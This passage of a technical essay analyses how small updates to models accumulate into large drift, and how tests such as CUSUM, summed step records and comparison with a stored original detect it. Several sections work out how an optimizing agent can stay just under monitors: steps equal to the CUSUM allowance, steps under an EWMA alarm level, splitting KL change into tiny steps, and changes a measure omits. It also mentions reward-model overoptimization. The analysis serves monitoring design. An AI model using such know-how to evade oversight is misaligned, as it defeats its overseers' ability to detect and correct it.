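$$b\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100}\right) \approx 4.2\,b.$$

This is far less, but the sum grows without limit, because the original data make up a smaller share of the training set each round.

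Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat repeated training on synthetic data as a random walk and ask how fast the datasets must grow to keep the model near its starting point. If the size of the dataset in round $i$ grows like $i^a$, the variance of the random error in that round is proportional to $1/i^a$. These variances add, and their sum stays finite if $a$ is greater than 1. A bias that is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size adds directly, in steps proportional to $1/i^{a/2}$, so $a$ must be greater than 2 to keep the total finite. If the bias doesn't shrink, no growth in the data prevents collapse.

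Xu and colleagues also give an example of a bias that is easy to miss. They ran 10,000 chains in which each round drew 100 samples from a bell curve, estimated its variance and passed the estimate to the next round. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the previous variance on average. Even so, about 10% of the chains had lost at least 95% of their variance after 100 rounds, and over 70% had done so after 500.

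The errors in this example multiply instead of adding, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. On a logarithmic scale, each round therefore has a bias of about −0.01 and a random variation of about 0.14. The crossover formula gives $(0.14/0.01)^2$, or about 200 rounds. This fits the simulation well, where random variation still outweighs the bias after 100 rounds and most chains have collapsed after 500. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, likewise found that the spread of a bell curve falls to zero after roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round. They also analyzed word frequencies and found that the time until a model stops producing a word is about proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

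Several later papers study training in which every round includes some fresh real data. In the simplest model, a fresh share of 10% removes 10% of the accumulated error each round, so the total from a constant bias of $\mu$ per round levels off at $10\mu$, which may still be large. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies such mixtures for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It shows that cutting this process short is enough by itself to pull the models progressively away from the real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites earlier findings that performance can decline even when synthetic data are only a small part of the training set. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse typically appears within a few generations if each one receives too little fresh data.

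Changing the training procedure can also slow the decline. The method in *ForTIFAI* (2025) ignores words that the model predicts with high confidence, since these are more likely to come from a machine. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing.

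## An optimizer that chooses steps just under the threshold

A lender can also let software choose the updates. Each month the software tries many changes to the loan program's weights, discards those that exceed the per-step tolerance, and releases the one with the highest expected profit. This software is an optimizer. A team of developers who adjust their proposals until they pass an approval test is, in effect, an optimizer too. Even if the lender measures every step exactly, an optimizer's total drift over $N$ updates can reach the full $N\varepsilon$.

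Suppose profit rises by $g$ for every unit that the weights move in the most profitable direction. A step $s$ at an angle $\theta$ to that direction raises profit by

$$g\,|s|\cos\theta \le g\,\varepsilon.$$

The two sides are equal only if the step has its full permitted length and points exactly in the most profitable direction, so the optimizer takes that step. If the most profitable direction stays the same every month, the optimizer repeats the step, and total drift after $N$ months is $N\varepsilon$. The optimizer reaches this total by taking the best permitted step each month, without planning for it.

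Random steps of the same size would typically produce a drift of only $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, provided each step averages zero given everything that happened before. The optimizer breaks this condition because anyone who knows what it maximizes can predict its next step. After 100 steps of 0.01, its drift is 1. This is about four times 0.245, the drift that random steps meeting the condition have at most a 5% chance of reaching in that direction, by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality.

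If profit has a peak, the drift eventually stops. An optimizer that starts at a distance $R$ from the peak arrives after about $R/\varepsilon$ steps and stays there. The goal then limits the total drift, and the tolerance only determines how long it takes to get there. If the peak moves, for instance because interest rates change, the optimizer follows it, possibly back towards the original version.

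A lender who could measure the size and direction of every step exactly could add up the steps to get the total drift. In practice, measurements have errors, and the errors add up too.

### Three ways to test for drift

Suppose the lender worries that updates are lowering the approval rate. To check an update, the team sends 20,000 randomly chosen applicants to the current version and another 20,000 to the new one. If each version approves roughly half of them, the measured difference in approval rates has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points due to chance differences between the groups. We call this the measuring error, $\nu$. Every check uses new applicants, so the errors are independent. The team raises an alarm if the approval rate appears to fall by more than $3\nu$, or 1.5 points.

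Now let every update really lower the approval rate by $0.5\nu$, a quarter of a point. An alarm then requires a measuring error of more than $2.5\nu$ in the same direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens in 0.62% of checks, so the chance of passing 100 checks without an alarm is

$$0.9938^{100} \approx 0.54.$$

By then total drift is $50\nu$, and an approval rate that started at 60% has fallen to 35%. An alarm would also have been weak evidence of drift, because a program with no drift has a 13% chance of setting one off in 100 checks.

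The team could learn far more from the same 100 records by adding them up. The true steps add up to $50\nu$, while the errors partly cancel and typically add up to only $\nu\sqrt{100} = 10\nu$. If the team raises an alarm when the sum passes $25\nu$, it will miss this drift only 0.6% of the time, and it will raise a false alarm equally rarely when there is no drift.

The team could also keep a working copy of the original program, which may be expensive, and run 20,000 of this month's applicants through it. Comparing it with the current version involves a single measurement error of $\nu$, however many updates separate them. With the alarm at $3\nu$, a total drift of $5\nu$ goes undetected about 2% of the time, and a drift of $50\nu$ practically never does. Looking up the original's approval rate from its first month would be cheaper, but the applicants may have changed since then, and the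 team couldn't tell that apart from a change in the program.

The table gives the total drift that each test misses about half the time.

| Test | After 100 updates | After 10,000 updates | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each step alone | $50\nu$ | $3{,}600\nu$ | Nearly in proportion to $N$ |
| Add up the step records | $30\nu$ | $300\nu$ | With $\sqrt{N}$ |
| Compare with the stored original | $3\nu$ | $3\nu$ | None |

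The table's figures for the sum and the direct comparison are for a single check at the end, with the alarm set at three standard deviations of the error. A team that runs these tests after every update has to set the alarm somewhat higher to avoid false alarms, which raises the figures a little.

The entry of $3{,}600\nu$ assumes an alarm level above $3\nu$, because over 10,000 checks chance alone would almost certainly set off an alarm at $3\nu$. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 13%, the team has to raise the level to about $4.2\nu$, and steps of $0.36\nu$ then have the same 54% chance of passing every check. If the team instead leaves the level at $3\nu$ and withdraws only the updates that set off an alarm, over 99% of the $0.5\nu$ steps still go through, and drift grows in strict proportion to $N$.

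### Why no test of the step records can do much better

A cleverer test couldn't find much smaller drifts in the same step records. To show this, we compare a program with no drift, whose records contain only measuring error, with one that drifts by a total of $T$ in $N$ equal steps of $s = T/N$. A test is any rule that takes the $N$ records and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Its advantage is the probability of an alarm with the drift minus the probability without it. A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and one that ignores the records has an advantage of 0.

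The advantage can't exceed the total variation distance between the two cases. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, and the test raising an alarm is one such event. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) gives the equivalent result that the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss always add up to at least 1 minus this distance.

Total variation distance is awkward to calculate for many records at once, so the proof uses the KL divergence, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, taken over outcomes from one of the distributions. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation $\nu$ and averages that differ by $s$, it equals $s^2/2\nu^2$. The divergences of independent records add up, so for the whole set

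$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{N s^2}{2\nu^2} = \frac{T^2}{2N\nu^2}.$$

Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures. In the sharp form given in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), it states that total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Therefore

$$\text{advantage} \le \sqrt{\frac{T^2}{4N\nu^2}} = \frac{T}{2\nu\sqrt{N}}.$$

After 100 updates, no test of the step records can have an advantage of more than 0.5 in detecting a total drift of $10\nu$, which is 5 points of the approval rate. Smaller drifts are even harder to detect. *High-Dimensional Statistics* gives the example of $n$ observations with a standard deviation of 1, from which nobody can reliably tell whether the true average is 0 or $1/n$. For the lender, this corresponds to a total drift of $\nu$ spread evenly over all the updates, and after 100 updates no test can have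 an advantage of more than 0.05 in detecting it.

Suppose the team wants to catch a drift 90% of the time and accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm. This is an advantage of 0.8, so the drift must be at least $1.6\nu\sqrt{N}$, or $16\nu$ after 100 updates. The inequality is slightly generous, and the exact figure for bell-curve errors is about $26\nu$. Adding up the records achieves that exact figure. The reason is that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the records $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are with and without the drift, is

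$$\frac{s}{\nu^2}\,(y_1 + \dots + y_N) - \frac{N s^2}{2\nu^2}.$$

The records enter this formula only through their sum. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test based on the likelihood ratio minimizes the total of the two error probabilities. So for a drift in equal steps, no test has a lower total than an alarm that goes off when the sum of the records passes a well-chosen level.

If the steps are unequal, $Ns^2$ in the formula for the divergence becomes the sum of their squares. For a given total, that sum is smallest when all steps are equal. Equal steps are therefore the hardest to detect, so they are the right case for working out what a test can guarantee.

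Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound once the drift $T$ reaches $2\nu\sqrt{N}$, because it then only limits the advantage to 1, which is true of every test. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation* recommends the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality in that range, but by then the sum of the records is already a fairly good test.

Using four times as many applicants per check halves $\nu$ and therefore halves the drift that can stay hidden, but that drift still grows with $\sqrt{N}$. Comparing with the stored original avoids this limit because it adds a measurement that the step records don't contain.

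### Page's cumulative sum test

Adding up all the records since the start works less well if the drift starts late. If it begins after 900 updates, the errors from those 900 records already add up to about $30\nu$ and can hide the drift for a long time. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test that discards old records as long as they show no sign of drift. The test, called CUSUM (for cumulative sum), is still routinely used in quality control and has its own ISO standard, *Control charts* (2021).

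The test keeps a running count $C$, which starts at zero. After each check, the team adds the measured step $y_i$ and subtracts a fixed allowance $b$. If the result is negative, the count goes back to zero. If it exceeds the alarm level $h$, the team raises an alarm. In symbols,

$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} + y_i - b), \qquad \text{alarm if } C_i > h.$$

A second count with the signs reversed looks for drift the other way.

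*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through an example with simulated factory measurements. The target is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. After the seventh measurement, the true average rises to about 56.5. No measurement is more than three standard deviations from the target, so a chart that checks each one separately raises no alarm. The chapter then applies CUSUM, a cumulative sum method, with an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 5, both in standard deviations. Before the eighth measurement, the cumulative sum is 0.14.

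| Measurement | Distance above target | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 8th | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9th | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10th | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11th | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12th | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at the 12th measurement, the fifth after the change. In a factory, each record is one product's distance from a fixed target. For the lender, each record is the measured step from one version to the next, so a lasting shift in the records means the program keeps moving.

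*Time Weighted Control Charts* also gives the average number of checks before an alarm. Multiplying that number by the step size gives the average drift by the time of the alarm.

| True step | Each record alone, alarm at $3\nu$ | CUSUM, $b = 0.5\nu$, $h = 5\nu$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 checks (false alarm) | 465 checks (false alarm) |
| $0.5\nu$ | 155 checks, drift $78\nu$ | 38 checks, drift $19\nu$ |
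| $1\nu$ | 44 checks, drift $44\nu$ | 10 checks, drift $10\nu$ |
| $3\nu$ | 2.0 checks, drift $6\nu$ | 2.6 checks, drift $8\nu$ |

These figures are for alarms in both directions. CUSUM catches small steps about four times as fast as a test that judges each record alone, and it gives fewer false alarms. The single-record test is slightly faster for large steps, so engineers often run both together.

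Page had no proof that the test was the best available, but later statisticians supplied one. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Gary Lorden's work, recounts, Lorden showed in 1971 that when false alarms must be very rare, CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give that delay as roughly $|\ln\alpha|$ divided by the KL divergence of a single record, where $\alpha$ is the permitted rate of false alarms per check. For steps of size $s$ this is

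$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{2\nu^2\,|\ln\alpha|}{s^2}, \qquad \text{drift by then} \approx \frac{2\nu^2\,|\ln\alpha|}{s}.$$

If the lender accepts one false alarm per million checks, even the best test takes about 110 checks to detect steps of $0.5\nu$, which by then add up to $55\nu$. It takes about 440 checks to detect steps of $0.25\nu$, which by then add up to $110\nu$. Smaller steps therefore take the agent farther before they are detected. These figures assume that the drift, once it starts, has a constant size that the team knew when it designed the test. An optimizer can vary the size of its steps, so the lender can't treat these delays as guaranteed.

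### What CUSUM permits without noise

There is a firmer guarantee, which doesn't depend on how the steps vary. Leave out measuring error, so that every record equals the true step. The count can never be lower than the plain sum of all steps minus all allowances, because sending it back to zero can only raise it. As long as there has been no alarm, the count is also at most $h$. Together these give

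$$T - Nb \le C_N \le h, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \le h + Nb.$$

An agent reaches this limit if its steps first bring the count up to $h$ and each later step is exactly $b$. The total still grows linearly, by $b$ per update. With $h = 2$ and $b = 0.1$ in units of the per-step tolerance, the limit is 12 units after 100 updates, compared with 100 under the tolerance alone. After 10,000 updates it is 1,002 units instead of 10,000. The lender has cut the rate of drift by about 90%, but the total can still grow indefinitely.

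If the measurements contain error, then by the same reasoning the sum of the recorded values is at most $h + Nb$. The true total can exceed this limit by the accumulated error, which is typically around $\nu\sqrt{N}$.

Setting $b$ to zero would remove the linear term, but random errors alone would then eventually push the count over any fixed $h$. With $h = 5\nu$, this takes about 38 checks on average. The table gives the same figure for steps of $0.5\nu$, where the step and the allowance cancel and only the errors move the count. To avoid these false alarms without an allowance, the team would have to raise $h$ in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, which gives the same limit as adding up all the records.

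Choosing the alarm level, $h$, involves a similar trade-off. Xie and colleagues simulated a series whose average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to see by eye. CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later. Halving $h$ would have detected it sooner but also caused a false alarm at the 112th observation, before anything had changed. More accurate measurements let the team lower both $b$ and $h$.

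If the team restarts the count after an alarm without first undoing the drift, it allows the agent another $h$. A common refinement is to restart at $h/2$ in case the correction failed. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts*, this cuts the average time to catch a step of $1\nu$ from 10.4 checks to 6.35, while false alarms come every 430 checks instead of 465.

The exponentially weighted moving average, another popular chart, permits even larger steps. It gives the newest record a weight of, say, 0.2 and the previous average a weight of 0.8. With an alarm level that produces as many false alarms as CUSUM, it takes 40 checks on average to catch steps of $0.5\nu$, almost as few as CUSUM's 38. But without noise, the moving average of equal steps never rises above the size of one step, and the alarm level in this example settles at $0.98\nu$. An agent could therefore take steps of just under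 $0.98\nu$ indefinitely, nearly twice CUSUM's allowance, because the weight of each old record shrinks with every check.

### Selection has the same effect without any intent

Steps can point in one direction even if nobody wants a large change or knows the threshold, as when a team trains ten candidates each month and releases the best one. Suppose each candidate's score differs from the current version's by a random amount that follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of ten is then on average $1.54\sigma$ better than the current version. After 100 months the score has risen by about $154\sigma$, whereas releasing a random candidate each month would typically have moved it by $10\sigma$ up or down. The average monthly gain grows slowly with the number of candidates, from $0.56\sigma$ for the best of two to $2.51\sigma$ for the best of 100.

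With a per-step tolerance, selection produces almost as much drift as the optimizer's worst case. Suppose the candidates' changes are spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The largest of ten averages $\tfrac{9}{11}\varepsilon$, so selecting the largest at each of $N$ steps produces, on average, 82% of the maximum drift $N\varepsilon$. With 100 candidates per step, it produces 98%.

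Selection also moves other traits that happen to be correlated with the score. Let the weight on the applicant's postcode vary among the candidates with its own standard deviation $\sigma$, and let its correlation with profit be 0.1. Differences in postcode weight then account for only 1% of the variation in profit. Choosing the most profitable of ten candidates still raises the postcode weight by an average of

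$$0.1 \times 1.54\,\sigma = 0.154\,\sigma$$

per month. By the crossover formula for bias and random variation, this bias overtakes the noise after $(1/0.154)^2$, or about 42 steps.

| Months | Typical random drift in postcode weight | Drift from selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.2\sigma$ | $1.5\sigma$ |
| 42 | $6.5\sigma$ | $6.5\sigma$ |
| 100 | $10\sigma$ | $15\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $32\sigma$ | $154\sigma$ |

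The team in this example never looks at the postcode weight. If someone started recording it, the bias would take about 170 months to reach two standard errors, and by then the weight would have moved by $26\sigma$.

Animal and plant breeders have long used the same arithmetic. The breeder's equation predicts how much the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$R = h^2 S.$$

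Here $R$ is the response and $S$ is the selection differential, the difference between the selected parents' average and the whole population's. The heritability $h^2$ is the share of the variation that parents pass on (this $h$ is unrelated to the alarm level). For software that starts each round from an exact copy of the last winner, the heritability is 1. *Greater climate change adaptation potential in populations of Quercus macrocarpa*, a study of bur oaks, calculates $S$ as the covariance between a trait and relative fitness. The equation applies to oaks even without a breeder, as long as individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring.

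The value 1.54 corresponds to what breeders call selection intensity. *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* uses 1.76 for selecting the top tenth of a large population. The best of ten candidates scores lower on average, because about a third of groups of ten contain no candidate from the top tenth.

Breeders also correct for imperfect measurement. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* calculates the response in the selected trait by multiplying the intensity of selection by its accuracy. To get the response in another trait, it multiplies that result by the genetic correlation between the two. If the lender's profit forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with actual profit, the gain in profit falls from $1.54\sigma$ to $0.77\sigma$ a month. If the forecasting errors are unrelated to postcodes, the side effect on the postcode weight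 also halves, and the crossover comes after about 170 months instead of 42.

In dairy cattle, such a side effect added up over 40 years. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that annual milk yield per cow rose by 79% from 1964 to 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg. Breeders were selecting mainly for milk, but fertility fell as yield rose, both almost linearly. By 2004, cows took about 30 days longer to conceive than in 1964. That is less than a day per year, which a farmer comparing each year with the one before would hardly have noticed.

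The genetic correlation behind this decline seems to have been fairly weak. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites estimates of −0.18 and −0.15 between milk protein production and two measures of fertility, although the correlation was −0.37 for a third, conception at first insemination. The first two measures had heritabilities of only 0.04 and 0.02. Low heritability makes each generation's change small, but forty years of selection in the same direction still produced a large total change.

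Cattle also had an unselected population for comparison, which few agents have. Since 1964 the University of Minnesota had kept a line of Holsteins without genetic selection, in the same conditions as a line that it selected for milk. Milk and fertility followed the national trends in the selected line and stayed the same in the unselected line. With this fixed reference, researchers could attribute the changes mainly to selection rather than to better feed or a different climate.

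Populations often stop responding to selection once the useful genetic variation runs out, just as an optimizer stops at a peak, but the Holsteins showed no plateau in 40 years. Their fertility began to recover around 2000, when breeders started to select for health and reproduction as well as milk. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* describes this change as a key factor in the recovery, together with better herd management. Breeders could correct the side effect because they were measuring fertility. A lender could likewise include the postcode weight in the monthly score, but only after learning that it was drifting.

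## How the measure of change alters the growth

The linear and square-root laws hold for straight-line distance. Developers often measure change in other ways, such as comparing probabilities or counting changed decisions, and the same updates can then add up differently.

### KL divergence

Suppose the lender's program also quotes interest rates, which follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If an update shifts the average rate by $m$ points without changing the spread, the earlier formula for two bell curves gives a KL divergence of $m^2/2$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A per-step tolerance of 0.001 nats therefore allows a shift of up to $\sqrt{0.002}$, or about 0.045 points.

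| | Shift in the average rate | KL from the original | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.045 points | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 100 random steps | 0.45 points | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 100 steps in one direction | 4.5 points | 10 | 3.2 |

A hundred steps in one direction move the average 100 times as far as one step, and the KL formula squares that factor. Over $N$ steps, KL therefore grows in proportion to $N^2$ if the steps all go in one direction and in proportion to $N$ if their directions are random. The square root of KL after a hundred steps is 100 times its one-step value in the first case and 10 times in the second.

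A reviewer who adds up the KL divergences in the log gets 0.1 nats in both cases. For directed change, that is a hundredth of the true total. The sum of the steps can fall short like this because KL does not obey the triangle inequality: two steps of 0.001 nats in the same direction make 0.004. (The divergences in the proof about step records did add up, but they belonged to separate, independent measurements. Here a single distribution keeps moving.)

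Splitting a change into smaller steps is therefore even more effective than it is with a distance. A directed change of $K$ nats in $N$ equal steps takes $K/N^2$ per step, and the steps add up to only $K/N$. Developers who want to move the program by 10 nats can do it in 100 steps of 0.001, or in 1,000 steps of 0.00001 that add up to 0.01. A limit on the sum of the steps would not stop them, because they could always use smaller steps. Halving the 0.001 tolerance also delays the developers less than it would with a distance, since they need 141 steps to reach 10 nats instead of 200.

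The same arithmetic applies to small changes in most models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, use the general formula, which for a change of size $x$ in one parameter is

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} F x^2.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to that parameter. In the interest-rate example it equals 1.

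For large changes, the square root of KL can also fail as a distance, because its value between the first and last versions can exceed the sum over the steps. Suppose the first version of a program approves 0.1% of applicants at random, the second 10% and the third 50%. The square root of KL from each new version to the one before is 0.61 for the first step and 0.71 for the second, which add up to 1.32. From the third version directly to the first, it is 1.66.

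### Language models in reinforcement learning

Developers use KL to track how far training has moved a language model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring program rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained GPT-3 models this way without any penalty for leaving the initial model. KL from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps $N$, as it does under directed change; random steps would have made it grow in proportion to $N$. The scoring program was a model trained to predict human preferences. Its ratings kept rising, while those of a larger model that stood in for the human judges rose and then fell.

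The same paper also tested a method without cumulative steps. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest rating. Its KL is

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. It grows so slowly because every search starts from the initial model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from wherever the last one ended.

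Gao and colleagues trained their models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has a built-in per-step tolerance. For each word the model has sampled, PPO divides the word's new probability by its probability under a recent copy of the model. With a common setting, training gains nothing by pushing this ratio above 1.2 or below 0.8, though larger changes are still possible. PPO then makes a fresh copy, and the next update has the same allowance. If a word's probability starts at 1% and is multiplied by 1.2 at every update, it reaches 6.2% after ten updates and 38% after twenty.

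PPO thus compares policies step by step. Gao and colleagues note that it considerably slows the growth of KL from the initial model, but it sets no ceiling. Zhu and colleagues show that clipping the ratio limits the KL of each update even without an explicit penalty. If that limit is $K$, $N$ updates in the same direction can still produce a total KL of about $N^2K$ while the changes remain small. Some algorithms use a KL penalty instead, and *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that its reference can be either the recent policy or the initial model. The penalty restrains each step if the reference is the recent policy, and the total change if it is the initial model.

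More recent work suggests that drift in reinforcement learning is still largely directed. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied training in which a program checks whether answers are correct, for example in mathematics. They tested 13 settings with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to each weight's values during training and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains. In the main run, over 70% of the weights had an $R^2$ above 0.7. The log probabilities the model gave to the words in a fixed set of texts also moved in nearly straight lines.

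A high $R^2$ alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because even an unbiased random walk has an $R^2$ of about 0.44 on average when fitted against time. A better test is whether the line predicts later steps, which it would not do for a random walk. Wang and colleagues extrapolated the change over the first 300 steps without further training, and the resulting model's score on a mathematics competition kept improving up to about step 900. They attribute the straight paths to noise in the training signal. Errors in individual updates mostly cancel, while patterns that often lead to correct answers push the weights the same way every time, so the steady bias overtakes the noise.

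Direct measurements of KL show slower growth than the square law. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO, a popular successor to PPO, and no penalty for leaving the initial model. KL rose steadily from about 0.25 to 0.74 over 400 iterations, whereas under the square law it would have grown many thousandfold. The steps may have become smaller because less was left to learn. With PPO and a penalty tied to the initial model, KL stayed near 0.43. Slower growth can still do harm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from such training, describes runs in which KL from the initial model climbs without levelling off and the reward keeps rising, but scores on a separate test fall, typically between steps 100 and 300.

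### Counting changed decisions

The loan program's first measure of change, the number of decisions that differ, follows yet another law. Under random change it grows in proportion to $N$, because it is a squared distance. Each of the 10,000 decisions on file can be written as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. If two versions differ on $k$ applications, the squared straight-line distance between them is then $k$, because each difference contributes $1^2$.

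Suppose every update reverses 100 decisions chosen at random. At first, nearly all of them still match the original, so each reversal adds to the total drift. Later, more and more reversals restore an original decision. If a share $p$ of the decisions differs from the original, the next update adds $0.01(1-p)$ and removes $0.01p$. Starting from zero, this gives

$$p_N = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.98^N\right).$$

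| Updates | Random reversals | A new set of decisions each time | Square-root law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 10% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 31.8% | 50% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 100% | 10% |
| 200 | 49.1% | | 14.1% |

After ten updates, random reversals have changed almost as many decisions as the worst case would. After 100, they have changed more than four times as many as the square-root law predicts. The worst-case limit of $N\varepsilon$ still holds, but for a lender who measures drift this way, randomness does little to keep the total below that limit over the first few dozen updates.

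The count levels off at 50%, but by then the program agrees with the original only as often as a coin toss would. The ceiling is higher with more than two possible outcomes. A program that assigns each applicant to one of ten interest-rate bands, and changes bands at random, ends up differing from the original on 90% of applicants.

Zhu and colleagues counted the weights that training had left unchanged in published language models. Training on example answers left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 36% to 92%. But these figures depend on rounding, because the models' number format cannot record a change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's value. When Zhu and colleagues used larger training steps, most of the apparent stability disappeared.

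Rounding can also hide drift from a stepwise comparison. Suppose a weight of 1 grows by 0.001 at each step, and the training software keeps a more precise copy alongside the rounded one. The rounded value stays at 1 for three steps and then jumps by 0.008. Someone who compares only the rounded values sees no change in most steps.

### Square-root growth against an adversary

An optimizer that chooses the direction of every step can make total change grow in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square root. In differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about people, total privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps even when an adversary chooses every step.

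*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that can see how many of its employees are receiving cancer treatment. If the number goes up on the day someone joins, the employer can guess that the new employee is receiving treatment. To prevent this, the publisher adds random noise to each number. Under $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, changing one person's data can alter the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

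Here a step is one published statistic, and the total is the log-ratio for all of them together. This measures how strongly the published numbers indicate whether the employee's data are included. With independent noise, the probabilities multiply and the log-ratios add, so the worst case is $N\varepsilon$. For 100 statistics with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the worst case is 1.0, or a probability ratio of about 2.7.

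The worst case can happen, but it is extremely rare. In Steinke's example it requires all 100 noise values to be positive, which has a probability of $2^{-100}$. If the publisher accepts a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, the limit on the total becomes

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2N\ln(1/\delta)} + \frac{N\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.00001$, the first term is 0.480 and the second is 0.005, for a total of 0.485. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) states the theorem with a slightly larger second term, which gives 0.49. Either way, the limit is about half the worst case.

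| Statistics published | Worst case | Limit with $\delta = 0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.485 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 98 |

For fewer than 24 statistics, the plain sum is the better limit, and the publisher may use whichever is smaller.

These limits hold even if an adversary chooses what the publisher must release next. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) describes this as an experiment in which the adversary picks each database and query after seeing all earlier answers. The adversary still can't make every step count in the same direction, because the publisher draws fresh noise after each query, which the adversary can't predict or influence.

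The standard also limits how far the steps can go in one direction on average. Some results are more likely if the employee's data are included. But the probabilities of all results must add up to 1 with or without the data, so other results must be less likely. The positive and negative log-ratios therefore nearly cancel, and Steinke proves that their average is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.00005, or 1/200 of the largest possible step. This limit holds for every query the adversary could choose, whatever the earlier answers were, so the adversary cannot exceed it by adapting queries to those answers.

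The lender's per-step rule has no such effect. To limit total drift to the square root of the number of steps against an optimizer, the rule would have to keep the average change at each step close to zero, even when the optimizer chooses the step.

The coin is only nearly fair, so a linear term remains. This term is negligible for 100 statistics but makes up half of the limit for a million. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) therefore states the square-root law only for $N$ below $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is 10,000 in this example.

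### What a measure can miss

A tolerance limits only the changes that its measure includes. If the lender's rule counts only changed approvals, an update that raises interest rates without altering any approval has a measured change of zero. The developers can therefore raise rates by any amount, in one update or many, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The measure also excludes applicants unlike any on the file, so an update can completely change how the program treats them without using any of the allowance.

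Language models show similar gaps. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) examined GRPO training that restrained changes in the model's answers but not in the probabilities it gave to the text of the questions. KL from the initial model was about ten times as large for the questions as for the answers.

PPO's tolerance applies only to the words that the model samples. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with four possible actions. The old policy gives them probabilities of 85%, 0%, 15% and 0%. After several updates, the probabilities are 82%, 6.4%, 7% and 4.6%. If the model samples the first action, its new probability is 0.96 times the old one, well within the tolerance. But the two actions that the old policy never took now have a combined probability of 11%.

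Because KL is an average, it can also be small when a change is drastic but rare. Suppose one application in 100,000 contains a certain phrase. The old program approved 1% of such applications, and the new one approves them all. The KL from the new version to the old is 4.6 nats for those applications but only 0.00005 when averaged over all applicants, far below a tolerance of 0.001. Steinke says KL is a poor privacy standard because it is insensitive to rare events.

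The result also depends on the order in which KL compares the two versions. If the original approves half of all applicants at random and the current version refuses everyone, KL from the current version to the original is only 0.69 nats. In the opposite order it is infinite, because the original approves some applicants and the current version approves none. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes KL in the first order. *ARMOR* (2026) found that a model can therefore collapse onto a few of its original answers without a high penalty, and tracked KL in both orders to detect this.

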